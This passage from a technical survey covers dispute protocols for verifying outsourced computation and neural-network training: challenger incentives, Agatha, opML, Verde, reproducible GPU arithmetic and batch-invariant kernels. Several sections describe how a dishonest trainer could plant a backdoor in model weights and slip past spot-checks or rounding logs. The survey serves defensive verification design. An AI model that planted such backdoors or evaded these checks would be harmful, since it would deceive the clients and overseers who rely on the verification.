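R/A − d ≥ c                      (taking part pays)
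2R/(A + 1) − 2d ≤ R/A − d        (a second identity doesn't)
```

Taking part pays only if *R* is large, and a second identity is unprofitable only if *R* is small. Both can be true at once only if

```
A ≤ 1 + 2d/c
```

Anchuri and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any total reward that doesn't shrink as more identities join. If extra identities are cheap, an existing operator can always collect more of the reward at lower cost than a newcomer can.

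They apply the formula to TRACE, an attention test that Anchuri designed. On Arbitrum One, *c* is $1.00 an hour and *d* is $0.91, so the scheme supports only two operators. Making each proof cover 16 times as many values raises the limit to 29, but each identity must then cost at least $14 an hour, almost all of it spent on proofs with no other use. Proof of Diligence, a 2024 design, can't raise the limit this way because its cost per identity stays the same however long the program runs. It also proves only that a node has the Merkle root of the trace, which it could have got from someone else.

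The rollup can avoid the limit by reducing the total reward when too many identities join. Anchuri and colleagues give an example that pays 30 identities a total of $90 an hour. An arrangement of 30 operators with one identity each is stable, and each operator earns $1.09 an hour after costs. But 15 operators with two identities each is also stable, and each operator earns $3.18. The rollup might therefore pay for 30 independent checkers and get 15. The analysis also assumes that operators don't collude or sell each other the values from their runs.

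A node that passes the test isn't required to challenge a false result, and it may not have the money for the bond. To keep five operators ready to post bonds, Anchuri and colleagues add a reward of $308 an hour. The two rewards total about $3.5 million a year, which the rollup would pay even if nobody tried to cheat.

### When the penalty returns to the cheater

Even certain detection doesn't deter a proposer that gets its deposit back. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows that a proposer can recover most of its deposit from independent challengers, even without challenging itself from a second account. Suppose several challengers have opened disputes over the same false result, and the first to win gets the reward. The proposer can choose which dispute to lose first, so it auctions off that choice. Everyone knows the size of the reward, and the bids come close to it.

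Lee models a sale in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The deposit is *D*, the winning challenger gets a share α of it, and *n* bidders value the reward at amounts spread evenly over a range of width μ. The proposer's expected loss is

```
(1 − α) · D + 2μ / (n + 1)
```

If the winner receives the whole 100 ETH deposit and nine bidders' valuations vary by 1 ETH, the proposer loses only 0.2 ETH on average. The winning challenger makes 0.1 ETH before costs. A bigger reward doesn't help the challengers, because they bid more for it.

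Lee concludes that a bidder will join if μ is more than *n* + 1 times the cost of taking part. But this compares the cost with the winner's profit, and each bidder has only a one-in-*n* chance of winning. To break even on average, μ must be more than *n*(*n* + 1) times the cost. With nine bidders, that is 90 times the cost rather than 10. Auctions with many bidders are therefore less likely than Lee's theorem implies. But the proposer needs only two bidders to get back all but about 0.7 ETH of its 100 ETH.

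One defense is to pay the winner less. According to Lee, Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1% of the forfeited money, although its governing organization can award more. This preserves the penalty but gives people less reason to check. Lee suggests holding the reward until all disputes over a result have ended, so that the proposer gains nothing by losing one of them first. Attackers could still copy challenges they see waiting to enter the blockchain. Lee also suggests that challengers post a hash of their decision and reveal the decision later. This hides what they decided but requires extra transactions, and the hash itself may reveal that a challenge is coming.

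Lee and colleagues studied whether any rule can both cover honest challengers' costs and make a caught cheater lose at least a fraction η of its deposit. They consider a single challenge with *N* challengers, fewer than half of whom collude with the proposer, and assume that an honest challenge always exposes the fraud. If only one challenger can win and the proposer sells the right to go first, a colluder can outbid everyone because the money stays within the group. If the block builder sells that right, honest challengers bid away nearly all the reward and can't recover what they spent on finding the fraud. If the order is random, the reward must be at least *N* times the cost of finding the fraud, plus the cost of one dispute.

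They recommend sharing the reward equally among everyone who submits a valid challenge, so that the order no longer matters. With total costs of *c* per challenger and *A* colluders, they calculate that a deposit of

```
D ≥ c · A / (1 − η)
```

is enough, regardless of the number of honest challengers. If 40 of 100 challengers collude, each spends 0.1 ETH, and the cheater must lose 70%, the deposit is 13.3 ETH. The challengers share three-quarters of it, which exactly covers their costs. But with 200 challengers and the same 40 colluders, costs rise to 20 ETH, more than the entire deposit. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the formula stops working once colluders make up less than a fraction 1 − η of the challengers.

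Sharing isn't cheaper than a random draw either, because the reward has to cover the cost of *N* disputes instead of one. Sharing does prevent anyone from profiting by buying a place at the front of the queue. The assumption that colluders are a minority is also hard to guarantee when anyone can open more accounts.

History commitments make it even harder to reward the right people. Since anyone can make the next correct move, an attacker can copy an honest party's move, get it onto the blockchain first and collect the reimbursement. Alvarez and colleagues don't prevent this in BoLD, but they limit the damage by making a duplicate move much cheaper than the original. The cheater has an even bigger advantage if a single cryptographic proof settles the dispute. It knows about the fraud before anyone else, so it can prepare a proof against itself, submit it from a second account as soon as the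 dispute opens, and take the reward before an honest challenger has finished computing one.

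## From processor instructions to training steps and tensor operators

A neural network is a program, so two parties could in principle compile it for a simple machine like Cannon and bisect its instructions. This would be far too slow for any large model. Developers have therefore defined bigger steps for the parties to dispute, such as one matrix multiplication or one update of all the weights.

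### Why instruction-level disputes don't fit

To bisect a disputed computation by instruction, a party has to run it on an emulator of the machine that defines those instructions. *Agatha* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that three image-recognition networks would take on average 620 times as long to run on the restricted machines then used for blockchain disputes as in ordinary software on a 24-core server. At that rate, a dispute over a week-long job would take about 12 years. The slowdown would be greater for a job that originally ran on a GPU.

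Programs for GPUs, called *kernels*, run on thousands of threads at once. The threads don't advance in any fixed order, so two parties have no single state "after the millionth instruction" to compare. Running one thread at a time, as Cannon does, would solve this but give up the parallelism that makes GPUs useful.

Formal verification can check, at the level of instructions, that a GPU kernel does what its developer intended, but it doesn't show that a particular party ran the kernel. The TensorLean system works on PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports that it proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs.

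The size of the state is also a problem. A Llama language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 32 GB at four bytes per parameter. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two more numbers for each parameter, which brings the training state to 96 GB. Many emulated machines can't hold that much, and a 32-bit MIPS processor can address only 4 GB. Hashing time is manageable, since Arun and colleagues report that hashing the state takes around 15 seconds, so the 40 hashes for a bisection would take only ten minutes.

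### Agatha: from operators to single multiplications

Zheng and colleagues pointed out that a neural network is already divided into steps. Developers describe it as a *computational graph*. Each node is an *operator*, a function such as matrix multiplication, and the arrows between nodes carry *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers. Each party can compute an operator in its own way, using any number of threads, as long as the output is the same.

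Agatha, a system for disputes on Ethereum, first finds the operator where the parties diverge. It then divides that operator into *basic operations*, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and finds the disputed one. A contract performs that single operation, using integers to imitate floating-point arithmetic.

Take an operator that multiplies a small matrix by a column of two numbers:

```
| 1  2 |     | 5 |     | 17 |
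| 3  4 |  ×  | 6 |  =  | 39 |

1   1 × 5
2   2 × 6
3   3 × 5
4   4 × 6
5   5 + 12      (result of 1 plus result of 2)
6   15 + 24     (result of 3 plus result of 4)
```

Each party builds a Merkle tree over such a list. An entry contains an operation and its inputs, but not its result. Suppose one party claims that 2 × 6 is 13 and reports 18 instead of 17. Its first four entries match its opponent's, but its fifth is 5 + 13. The parties have also agreed on a version of the list without numbers, which gives the source of every input. It shows that the second input of entry 5 is the result of entry 2. The first party therefore has to open its entry 2, which is 2 × 6. The contract computes the product as 12, not 13, and rules against that party.

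Agatha needs the first phase because a network has too many basic operations to list. VGG16, the largest network Zheng and colleagues tested, has 186 operators but 30 billion basic operations, and a list of all those operations would take over 600 GB. With two phases, the parties need only a list of the operators and a list of the basic operations in one operator. The Merkle trees have 32 branches at each node because Zheng and colleagues found this number made disputes cheapest.

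Agatha's version of the software took 3.0% longer on average than the original. Submitting a result cost about as much in fees as three simple Ethereum payments, and the most expensive dispute cost as much as 86. Running VGG16 entirely on Ethereum would have used about 90 billion gas, enough to fill every block for 20 hours under the block gas limit at the time.

Zheng and colleagues measured the 3.0% on networks whose matrix multiplications already used whole numbers, for which the order of additions doesn't matter. They compared Agatha with ordinary software running the same networks, so the figure excludes any accuracy lost in the conversion to whole numbers. It also excludes the one-time preparation for disputes, which took 27 minutes for VGG16. Agatha covers only inference, and Zheng and colleagues left training for later work.

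### opML: from operators to processor instructions

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) keeps the emulated processor but is designed to use it as little as possible. It compiles the same source code twice, once for the party's own hardware and once for a MIPS machine that a contract can check. In the basic version, the parties to a dispute bisect the MIPS instructions of the whole network. This is slow, and the machine's 4 GB of memory can't hold a 7-billion-parameter language model, which takes up about 26 GB.

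The improved version first finds the disputed node of the computational graph, and the parties can use GPUs for this part. They then compile only that node to MIPS instructions and bisect those. The MIPS machine starts with the node's program and the Merkle root of its input data, but not the data itself. When the program needs a value, the machine fetches it by its hash and later discards it to free memory. Setting up this initial state on Ethereum would cost too much, so a party supplies a cryptographic proof that it set up the state correctly.

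The disputed node still runs on the slow emulator. If a network had 500 operators of equal size, emulating one of them at a 620-fold slowdown would take about 1.2 times as long as the original run. This is acceptable, but emulating one very large operator would take much longer. Conway and colleagues suggest adding more phases for such cases.

In exchange, opML can handle any program that compiles to MIPS, including decision trees and the code that prepares a model's input. Agatha's contract supports only 18 basic operations. A later system, Arbigraph, is meant to provide opML's generality without emulating a processor. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, the parties in Arbigraph first commit to a graph that includes the program's branches and loops. Each party then builds a second graph of what it executed and commits to the result.

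Conway and colleagues also sketched how to extend opML to training. The parties would first find the disputed training step, then the disputed node within that step, and then the disputed instruction within that node. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* credits opML with first proposing refereed delegation for large neural networks, although Agatha had appeared in 2021. The paper also notes that Conway and colleagues gave no experimental evidence that the approach works at scale.

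### Verde, phase 1: finding the training step

Verde (Arun and colleagues, February 2025) describes in detail how the protocol works for training. The bisection stops at a single operator rather than a processor instruction, so nobody needs an emulator. The referee must be able to run that operator, which an ordinary computer can do but an Ethereum contract can't.

Training repeats the same step many times. In each step, the *forward pass* runs the network on a batch of training examples. The *backward pass* computes how each weight contributed to the error, and the optimizer adjusts the weights. Before the job starts, the client fixes the initial weights, the data, the optimizer and the batch size. The referee knows all of these and the computational graph, but can't run the training.

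The first phase treats each training step as one step of the trace. Verde's parties save a limited number of checkpoints and add more only where they disagree. It would be simpler for each party to hash its state after every step and send the referee the whole list, but for a run of 8,000 steps on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the hashing would take 33 hours.

Suppose each party saves 20 checkpoints during the 8,000 steps, one every 400 steps. Party B trains on the wrong data in step 5,130:

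| Level | Steps each party runs | Distance between checkpoints | Last agreement | First disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 8,000 | 400 | After step 4,800 | After step 5,200 |
| First rerun | 400 | 20 | After step 5,120 | After step 5,140 |
| Second rerun | 20 | 1 | After step 5,129 | After step 5,130 |

This is the same search as splitting a stretch into *k* parts instead of two. Arun and colleagues chose it over plain bisection because sending up to 100 hashes at once is more efficient than running more rounds.

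Like bisection, this search can miss an earlier error whose effects have disappeared by the next checkpoint. It can also pick too late a step if the cause was a temporary hardware fault. Suppose a memory error altered B's weights in step 5,130. When B reruns the steps between the checkpoints, the error probably doesn't recur, and B's new hashes match the honest party's through step 5,199. But B has already committed to a false hash for step 5,200, so the search picks that step. B loses because it can't justify the hash, even though nothing went wrong in step 5,200.

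### What checkpoints cost

With *N* checkpoints at each level, a party first reruns 1/*N* of the training, then 1/*N* of that stretch, and so on. The total share is at most

```
1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + ... = 1/(N − 1)
```

In the example, each party reruns 400 steps, then 20, and finally the disputed step itself for the second phase. That makes 421 of 8,000 steps, or 5.3%. More checkpoints reduce the recomputation but take more storage. For the same Llama model:

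| Checkpoints per level | Share of training rerun | Storage for weights only | Storage with Adam's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

The storage figures follow from the size of the model. Arun and colleagues give similar amounts for the weights alone, a few hundred gigabytes and a few terabytes. But a party can't resume training with Adam from the weights alone, so the last column is closer to what it needs. It also has to keep every checkpoint from the original run until the dispute window closes, because it doesn't know which one it will need.

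Arun and colleagues measured how long it takes to hash the weights and Adam's values together on an Apple M3 chip:

| Model | Parameters | Time per hash |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | Under 1 second |
| Llama-1B | 1 billion | About 2.5 seconds |
| Llama-8B | 8 billion | About 15 seconds |

For Llama-8B, 20 hashes take five minutes, which is negligible in a long training run. But Verde's hash also covers every tensor the network produces during the step, so the real times should be longer.

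*Verde Verification System In Production*, by Verde's developer Gensyn, describes a slightly different first phase. Each party commits to every training step and combines these commitments in a higher-level Merkle tree, which the referee then searches. Like a history commitment in a blockchain dispute, the tree binds the party to its whole trace in advance. However, each party must compute a hash after every step, which the nested checkpoints were meant to avoid.

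### Phase 2: finding the operator

After the first phase, the parties agree on the state before one training step and disagree on the state after it. The referee could rerun that step, but it would have to download a checkpoint of many gigabytes and have enough memory to train the model. The second phase is therefore a search for the first operator within that step where the parties diverge.

The computational graph that developers write usually covers only the forward pass. Verde extends it with nodes for the backward pass and the optimizer's update, so that it contains all the work in a training step. It lists the nodes in a fixed order in which each node comes after the ones that supply its inputs. A model with a single weight shows how this works. The weight is 2, the training input is 3 and the correct answer is 5:

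| Node | Operator | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply | Weight 2, training input 3 | Prediction 6 |
| 2 | Subtract | Prediction 6, correct answer 5 | Error 1 |
| 3 | Multiply | Error 1, training input 3 | Gradient 3 |
| 4 | Subtract 0.1 × gradient from weight | Weight 2, gradient 3 | New weight 1.7 |

In a real network, each of these values would be a tensor with up to billions of numbers. The parties therefore write a record for each node that contains only hashes of the tensors. It has five fields:

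- the nodes that supply its inputs
- the nodes that use its outputs
- the operator and its settings
- a hash of each input tensor
- a hash of each output tensor

Each party hashes each of its records and sends the referee the list of hashes. The referee finds the first place where the two lists differ and asks both parties for the full record of that node. For a graph with 10,000 nodes, each list would be only 320 kB.

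A party's software may rearrange the graph to make it run faster, so the parties need a way to tell which node of the original graph they are disputing. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a compiler that tracks the original nodes by number. If it splits a node into a transposition, a multiplication and an addition, each of the three carries the original node's number. The compiler can merge them again only if all three have the same number.

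### Why the two phases need the same hash

The hash that a party sends in the first phase has to be the Merkle root of the node records from the second. Suppose the first phase used an ordinary hash of the weights instead. Party B could plant a backdoor in the weights during step 5,130, send the hash of the altered weights, and then send the correct node records when the referee asks for them. Both parties' lists of records would be identical, so the referee would have no operator to check and couldn't tell which party's final weights were false.

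In Verde, the referee builds a Merkle tree from a party's list of record hashes and compares its root with the one the party sent in the first phase. If the roots differ, the party loses immediately. B therefore can't send the correct records, because their root is the honest party's and not the one B sent. It has to send records that lead to its false result, and at least one of them must be wrong.

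The root also commits the party to the new weights, because the records of the update nodes contain their hashes.

### The referee's three cases

At the first node where the lists differ, the two records must differ in at least one field. How the referee settles the dispute depends on which field it is. In the one-weight example, party B could have changed the step in several ways:

| What differs | What B did | How the referee decides | Runs an operator? |
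|---|---|---|---|
| Graph structure | Used 0.01 instead of 0.1 in node 4 | Looks up the client's specification | No |
| Input hash, from data or checkpoint | Used training input 4 in node 1 | Asks for a membership proof | No |
| Input hash, from an earlier node | Used error 0 in node 3 | Looks at the output hash in node 2's record | No |
| Output hash | Reported 7 as the output of node 1 | Multiplies 2 by 3 | Yes |

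If the two parties' records differ in structure, the referee can compare them with the client's graph to see which one matches. This case includes a party that leaves out a layer, connects two nodes wrongly or changes a setting.

If the parties' records differ in an input hash, the referee can decide from the input alone, although a false input usually makes the output false too. If the input comes from the training data or from the checkpoint before the step, both parties have already agreed on a Merkle root for it, and only the honest party can prove that its value belongs under that root. If the input comes from another node, that node appears earlier in the list, so the parties have the same record for it. That record contains the hash of the node's output, and the referee checks which party used it.

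If the parties agree on the operator and its inputs but claim different output hashes, one of them sends the input tensors to the referee, which checks them against the agreed hashes. The referee then runs the operator and compares the hash of its result with the two claimed hashes.

Only the last case requires arithmetic on tensors. Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They name the multiplication of queries and keys in the attention layers as the largest operator in most language models. It can be divided into multiplications of a matrix by a single column of numbers, each of which needs a few dozen megabytes of memory even for long texts. If this is still too much for the referee, the parties can add another phase to find the disputed piece. Agatha narrows the dispute until the referee has only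 one addition or multiplication to check.

These comparisons work only if all honest parties compute identical bits, which Verde ensures with a library called RepOps. TAO, the protocol by Yao and colleagues, also narrows disputes to a single operator, but it applies its tolerance for numerical differences at that operator.

### Checking generated text in one pass

Gensyn describes two ways to reduce the work of the second party, which otherwise has to run the whole job again.

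The first applies to text generation. A language model produces one token per forward pass, and each pass needs the token from the one before, so a 500-token reply takes 500 sequential passes. Someone checking a finished reply already has all the tokens, so they can feed the prompt and the reply to the model together and get the scores for all 500 positions in a single pass. *Causal masking*, a standard part of such models, ensures that the scores at each position depend only on the tokens before it. The checker then compares each token with the one the model would have chosen. If the model chose its tokens at random according to their scores, the checker also needs the random seed.

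The single pass does much of the same arithmetic, but far faster, because a GPU can work on all the positions in parallel. It keeps the full guarantee because the checker still tests every token. But the matrices have different shapes when the model handles 500 tokens at once, and ordinary GPU libraries may then add numbers in a different order, so the parties need software that gives the same bits for both shapes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve uses the same shortcut for cryptographic proofs, processing requests in batches after the model has answered them.

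### Rerunning one interval of training

Training has no such shortcut, because each step needs the weights from the step before. Gensyn's second method checks only part of the run. One party, the trainer, does the whole job, commits to its checkpoints and stores them. A blockchain then picks one interval between checkpoints at random, and a second party reruns it. If the second party's result doesn't match the checkpoint at the end of the interval, the two parties go through the usual dispute. With 20 intervals, the second party does 5% of the work.

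The trainer can't insert false weights between two intervals, because each interval starts from the checkpoint where the last one ended. But it can cheat within an interval and hope nobody checks that interval. If it plants a backdoor in one of 20 intervals, it escapes detection 95% of the time. One honest checker is therefore no longer enough to guarantee a correct result. The client has to rely on the trainer being rational and on the penalty being large enough to deter it.

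The penalty doesn't have to be very large to deter a lazy trainer. If the whole job costs $2,000 to run, skipping one of the 20 intervals saves $100. The chance of detection is one in 20, so the penalty must be more than $2,000. Skipping more intervals saves more money but raises the chance of detection in proportion, so the same penalty is enough. But if someone would gain $1 million from a backdoor that fits into one interval, the penalty has to be more than $20 million.

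The random choice improves on Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method in which the checker reruns the intervals where the weights changed most. Arun and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on Proof-of-Learning. Gensyn adds that such methods miss small changes to the training data, including those that plant a backdoor. A trainer who knows the checker looks for large changes can keep its changes small, but it can't predict a random draw.

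*OVIG* (2026) describes a related system, in which a committee replays parts of the training from committed checkpoints. The initial model, data, training rule and number of steps are fixed before training begins, and the committee can work out from them which examples belong in each batch. This matters because a trainer who could choose the batches afterwards might steer the model without breaking any rule that the replay tests.

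### Verde in use

Gensyn reports that it has deployed Verde in Judge, a system that uses AI models to evaluate answers. Companies often use closed commercial models for such evaluations, but these can change without notice, so repeating an evaluation may give a different result. In Judge's first application, AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem while the system revealed evidence step by step. Correct bets paid more if placed early. Judge then decided which answer was right, and anyone who doubted the decision could have it checked with Verde.

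The models that placed the bets came from RL Swarm, a project for training models across many computers that Gensyn no longer maintains. The company's current documentation centers on REE, a tool for reproducible inference that supports models with up to 72 billion parameters. According to Gensyn's *Introducing REE*, each run produces a receipt that ties the output to the model, the prompt and the settings. Another party can verify the receipt by rerunning the whole job on its own hardware. This is simpler than a dispute, but the checker must be able to run the model. If the outputs differ, the comparison alone doesn't show who is wrong.

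In April 2026 Gensyn also launched Delphi, a market where users trade on the outcomes of events. The press release *Gensyn Launches Delphi, the AI-Powered Information Market*, carried by the news agency AAP, says that verifiable AI models settle Delphi's markets.

A later version of the Verde research, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators*, won the best poster award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. It has one additional author, Jacob Lin, and its new title refers to the operators instead of the dispute protocol.

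## Making honest runs identical bit for bit

A hash mismatch proves that someone departed from the agreed program, deliberately or through a fault, only if all honest parties get exactly the same bits. Otherwise, an honest party can lose a dispute because of a rounding difference. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that settles disputes over model outputs by rerunning the model. According to the paper, a single bit of drift would make it impossible to tell honest disagreement from dishonesty.

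Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but this only makes a program repeat its own results on the same machine. The parties to a dispute may own different machines. Nvidia's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural network routines, says that no routine guarantees the same bits across chip designs, as *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes. *Hawkeye* gives a sum of four products as an example:

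```
65504 × 1  +  1 × 0.001  −  65504 × 1  +  1 × 0.001
```

The correct answer is 0.002. With 16-bit inputs, the matrix units of an Nvidia A100 return 0.0020 and those of an Nvidia L40S return 0, although neither chip is faulty.

To get around this, the parties can add in a fixed order, share a record of how they rounded, or calculate with whole numbers.

### Adding in a fixed order

Arun and colleagues credit Microsoft's RepDL, released in 2023, as the first open-source library to make operators reproducible by controlling the order of additions. Their own library, RepOps, extends the approach to language models. It multiplies an M × K matrix A by a K × N matrix B as follows:

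```
for i = 0 to M-1:             any order, in parallel
    for j = 0 to N-1:         any order, in parallel
        sum = 0
        for k = 0 to K-1:     fixed order
            sum = sum + A[i][k] * B[k][j]
        C[i][j] = sum
```

The two outer loops go through the entries of the result, which don't depend on each other, so a GPU can compute many at once. The inner loop adds up the terms of one entry and rounds after each addition, so every party has to run it in the same order. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices gives about a million separate sums to share among the GPU's threads, but multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices gives only 65,536, so RepOps leaves more of the GPU unused on small matrices.

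Fixing the order of additions doesn't remove every difference. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of RepOps that handles several other causes of mismatches. Some hardware calculates *a* × *b* + *c* in one instruction and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps does the same on all hardware. Averaging six numbers can also cause a mismatch, because an ordinary processor divides their sum by 6 while an Nvidia GPU multiplies it by a rounded value of 1/6. RepOps always multiplies. Different chips also produce different sequences of random numbers from the same seed, so RepOps calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position.

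Arun and colleagues compared the 2025 version of RepOps with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, running Nvidia's own routines. The table gives the extra time RepOps took:

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
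| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

DistilBERT has smaller matrices and uses several operators that Arun and colleagues had not optimized. They attribute the T4's poor results on Llama-1B to its smaller memory and lower memory bandwidth. For matrix multiplication alone, they measured an overhead for large matrices of 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090 and about 35% on a T4. For matrices of size 256, the overhead was around 200%. These measurements don't support the claim in their introduction that the overhead is below 30% on various GPUs.

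These overheads apply to each party, so two parties that train Llama-1B on A100s with RepOps together need about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run. On T4s the total is about 9.5 times that of an ordinary run, just within the limit of ten that Arun and colleagues give for refereed delegation as a whole.

The February 2025 version had three important limits. It supported only 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), although many models use 16 bits or fewer. Each party had to run the whole job on a single GPU. The hardware also had to follow the IEEE 754 standard for rounding, which Nvidia GPUs generally do for 32-bit numbers but less often for 16-bit ones.

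### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, leave the order of additions alone. The parties calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. A different order usually changes only the last digits of the 64-bit result, and rounding removes them. But two results can fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so the party that trains the model, the trainer, keeps a log of its rounding decisions. An auditor who repeats the run follows the log. If the parties were rounding to whole numbers, it would work like this:

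| Trainer's result | Auditor's result | Trainer's log | Both use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4999 | 2.5001 | Down | 2 |
| 2.0001 | 1.9999 | Ignore | 2 |

In the first row, the auditor would have rounded up to 3, but it follows the log and rounds down. The second row shows why the trainer can't log every decision. It rounded 2.0001 down to 2, but an auditor that rounded 1.9999 down would get 1. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" whenever its result is close enough to the rounded value.

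The method gave identical models on every pair of three Nvidia GPUs: the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 23-million-parameter image-recognition network, and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Arun and colleagues give the size of this GPT-2 as 1.5 billion parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

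The main drawback is the size of the log. For GPT-2, it takes 18 to 20 MB per training step after compression, and each step covers only 512 tokens. At 18 MB per step, the log takes about 35 kB per token, so a training run of 400 billion tokens would need 14 petabytes even if a larger model produced no more log data per token. Almost none of the log is useful, since the auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step. Rounding more coarsely reduced the number of corrections, to zero at the coarsest settings, but made training slower.

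The method also relies on the GPUs' results never differing by more than a certain bound. Srivastava and colleagues found that their bound was large enough for standard layers, but Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees it will always be large enough. The parties must also always calculate at a higher precision than the model needs, so they can't benefit from the speed of low-precision hardware.

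A dishonest trainer could also choose its rounding decisions to influence the model. If the auditor's results are close to a boundary in 20 places, the trainer can choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this choice would not let the trainer plant an arbitrary backdoor, because all of these models come from the correct data and settings and differ very little. Their argument requires the auditor to follow the log only where its own result is also near a boundary. Otherwise, a false entry in the log could change any number in the network by one unit in its last digit.

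### Using whole numbers

The networks that Zheng and colleagues tested with Agatha used whole numbers for matrix multiplication. Whole numbers can also represent fractions, as *fixed-point* numbers, if the parties agree on a fixed scale. With a scale of 1/1000, for example, they store 0.125 as 125. Adding fixed-point numbers requires no rounding, so the order of additions doesn't change the result as long as the total fits in the available space. The product of two signed 8-bit whole numbers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total has room for about 131,000 such products.

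The parties still have to round when they convert a total back to fewer digits, but they all round at the same point and by the same rule. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a language model run this way gave the same output hash on two families of processors, ARM and x86-64.

Using scaled whole numbers can reduce accuracy. With a scale of 1/1000, 0.0004 becomes 0, and a finer scale leaves less room for large numbers. Functions such as exponentials also need whole-number approximations. The client therefore gets a modified model, as with Solberg's proof system.

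Training is even harder because gradients, the values that determine how the weights change, vary greatly in size. Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit whole numbers for most of the matrix multiplications in a training run. They first let training adjust the scales along with the weights, but after about 2,000 steps the gradients in the first part of the network grew out of control. They fixed this by recalculating the scales from the weights at every step. The final loss (a measure of prediction error) was about 2.6, which still differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit version of the same model.

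### Matching answers from a busy server

For inference, the parties may get different results even on identical machines. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and its software chooses kernels based on the batch's size. The choice of kernels sets the order of additions, so the answer to a prompt can depend on how many other people were using the server. A challenger who reruns the prompt later can't recreate that batch.

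In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this as the main reason hosted models answer the same prompt differently even when they always pick the top-ranked token. The company asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

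The solution is *batch-invariant* kernels, which give a request the same output bits whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's library. Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens, can require very long sums. The usual software splits each sum into enough parts to keep the GPU busy. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part instead, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always has three parts of 256 and one of 232.

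With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, the time for 1,000 short replies rose from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if even one request in a batch needs identical bits, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, and throughput falls by 56%. A provider whose every answer is open to dispute would normally face this slowdown.

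*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast kernels. Many of them are already batch-invariant, and results differ because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values through which the batch affects this choice, six for Llama-3.1-70B, and fixes them in advance. On four H100 GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard settings of two popular inference programs, vLLM and SGLang. Their built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as those settings.

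Detent also lets a verifier check a finished reply in a single pass, which requires the recalculated token scores to match the originals bit for bit. Xin and colleagues generated 512 replies on each of three models, recalculated the token scores, and found that every one matched exactly.

However, the results match only between parties that use the same model, software, type and number of GPUs, and fixed values. A provider would have to commit to all of these along with the weights. Fewer parties could then challenge it, and those that could would be more likely to share a bug or hardware defect. Some 8-bit formats are also unsuitable because they set the scale by the largest value in the whole batch, so other people's requests affect the result again.

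The referee doesn't need the same GPU as the parties, because *Hawkeye* can reproduce an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, provided that the referee knows which GPU they used. The parties can keep their usual kernels. Nvidia doesn't fully document how its matrix units add, so *Hawkeye* worked it out by experiment. In one test, some terms of a sum were very large values that cancel out, and the others were tiny. The tiny terms survive if the hardware adds the large ones to each other first, but rounding wipes out some of them if it mixes the two kinds. Repeating this for every possible group of terms reveals the order of addition. The reproduction was exact in every test, on three generations of GPU and with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, including products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

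### Training on many GPUs

Spreading a job over several GPUs splits its sums further. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number of GPUs can noticeably change a model's answers, especially those of reasoning models. For inference, *CoRun* (2026) describes kernels that add in a fixed tree-shaped order, so the result doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.

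Donaghy and colleagues, who work at Gensyn, did the same for training. They used RepOps on 48 H100s to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. In each step, every GPU calculates gradients from its share of the data, and the cluster adds them up. The GPUs were in six groups of eight. Within each group, the software always adds the gradients in order from the first GPU to the eighth. It then combines the six totals in pairs:

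```
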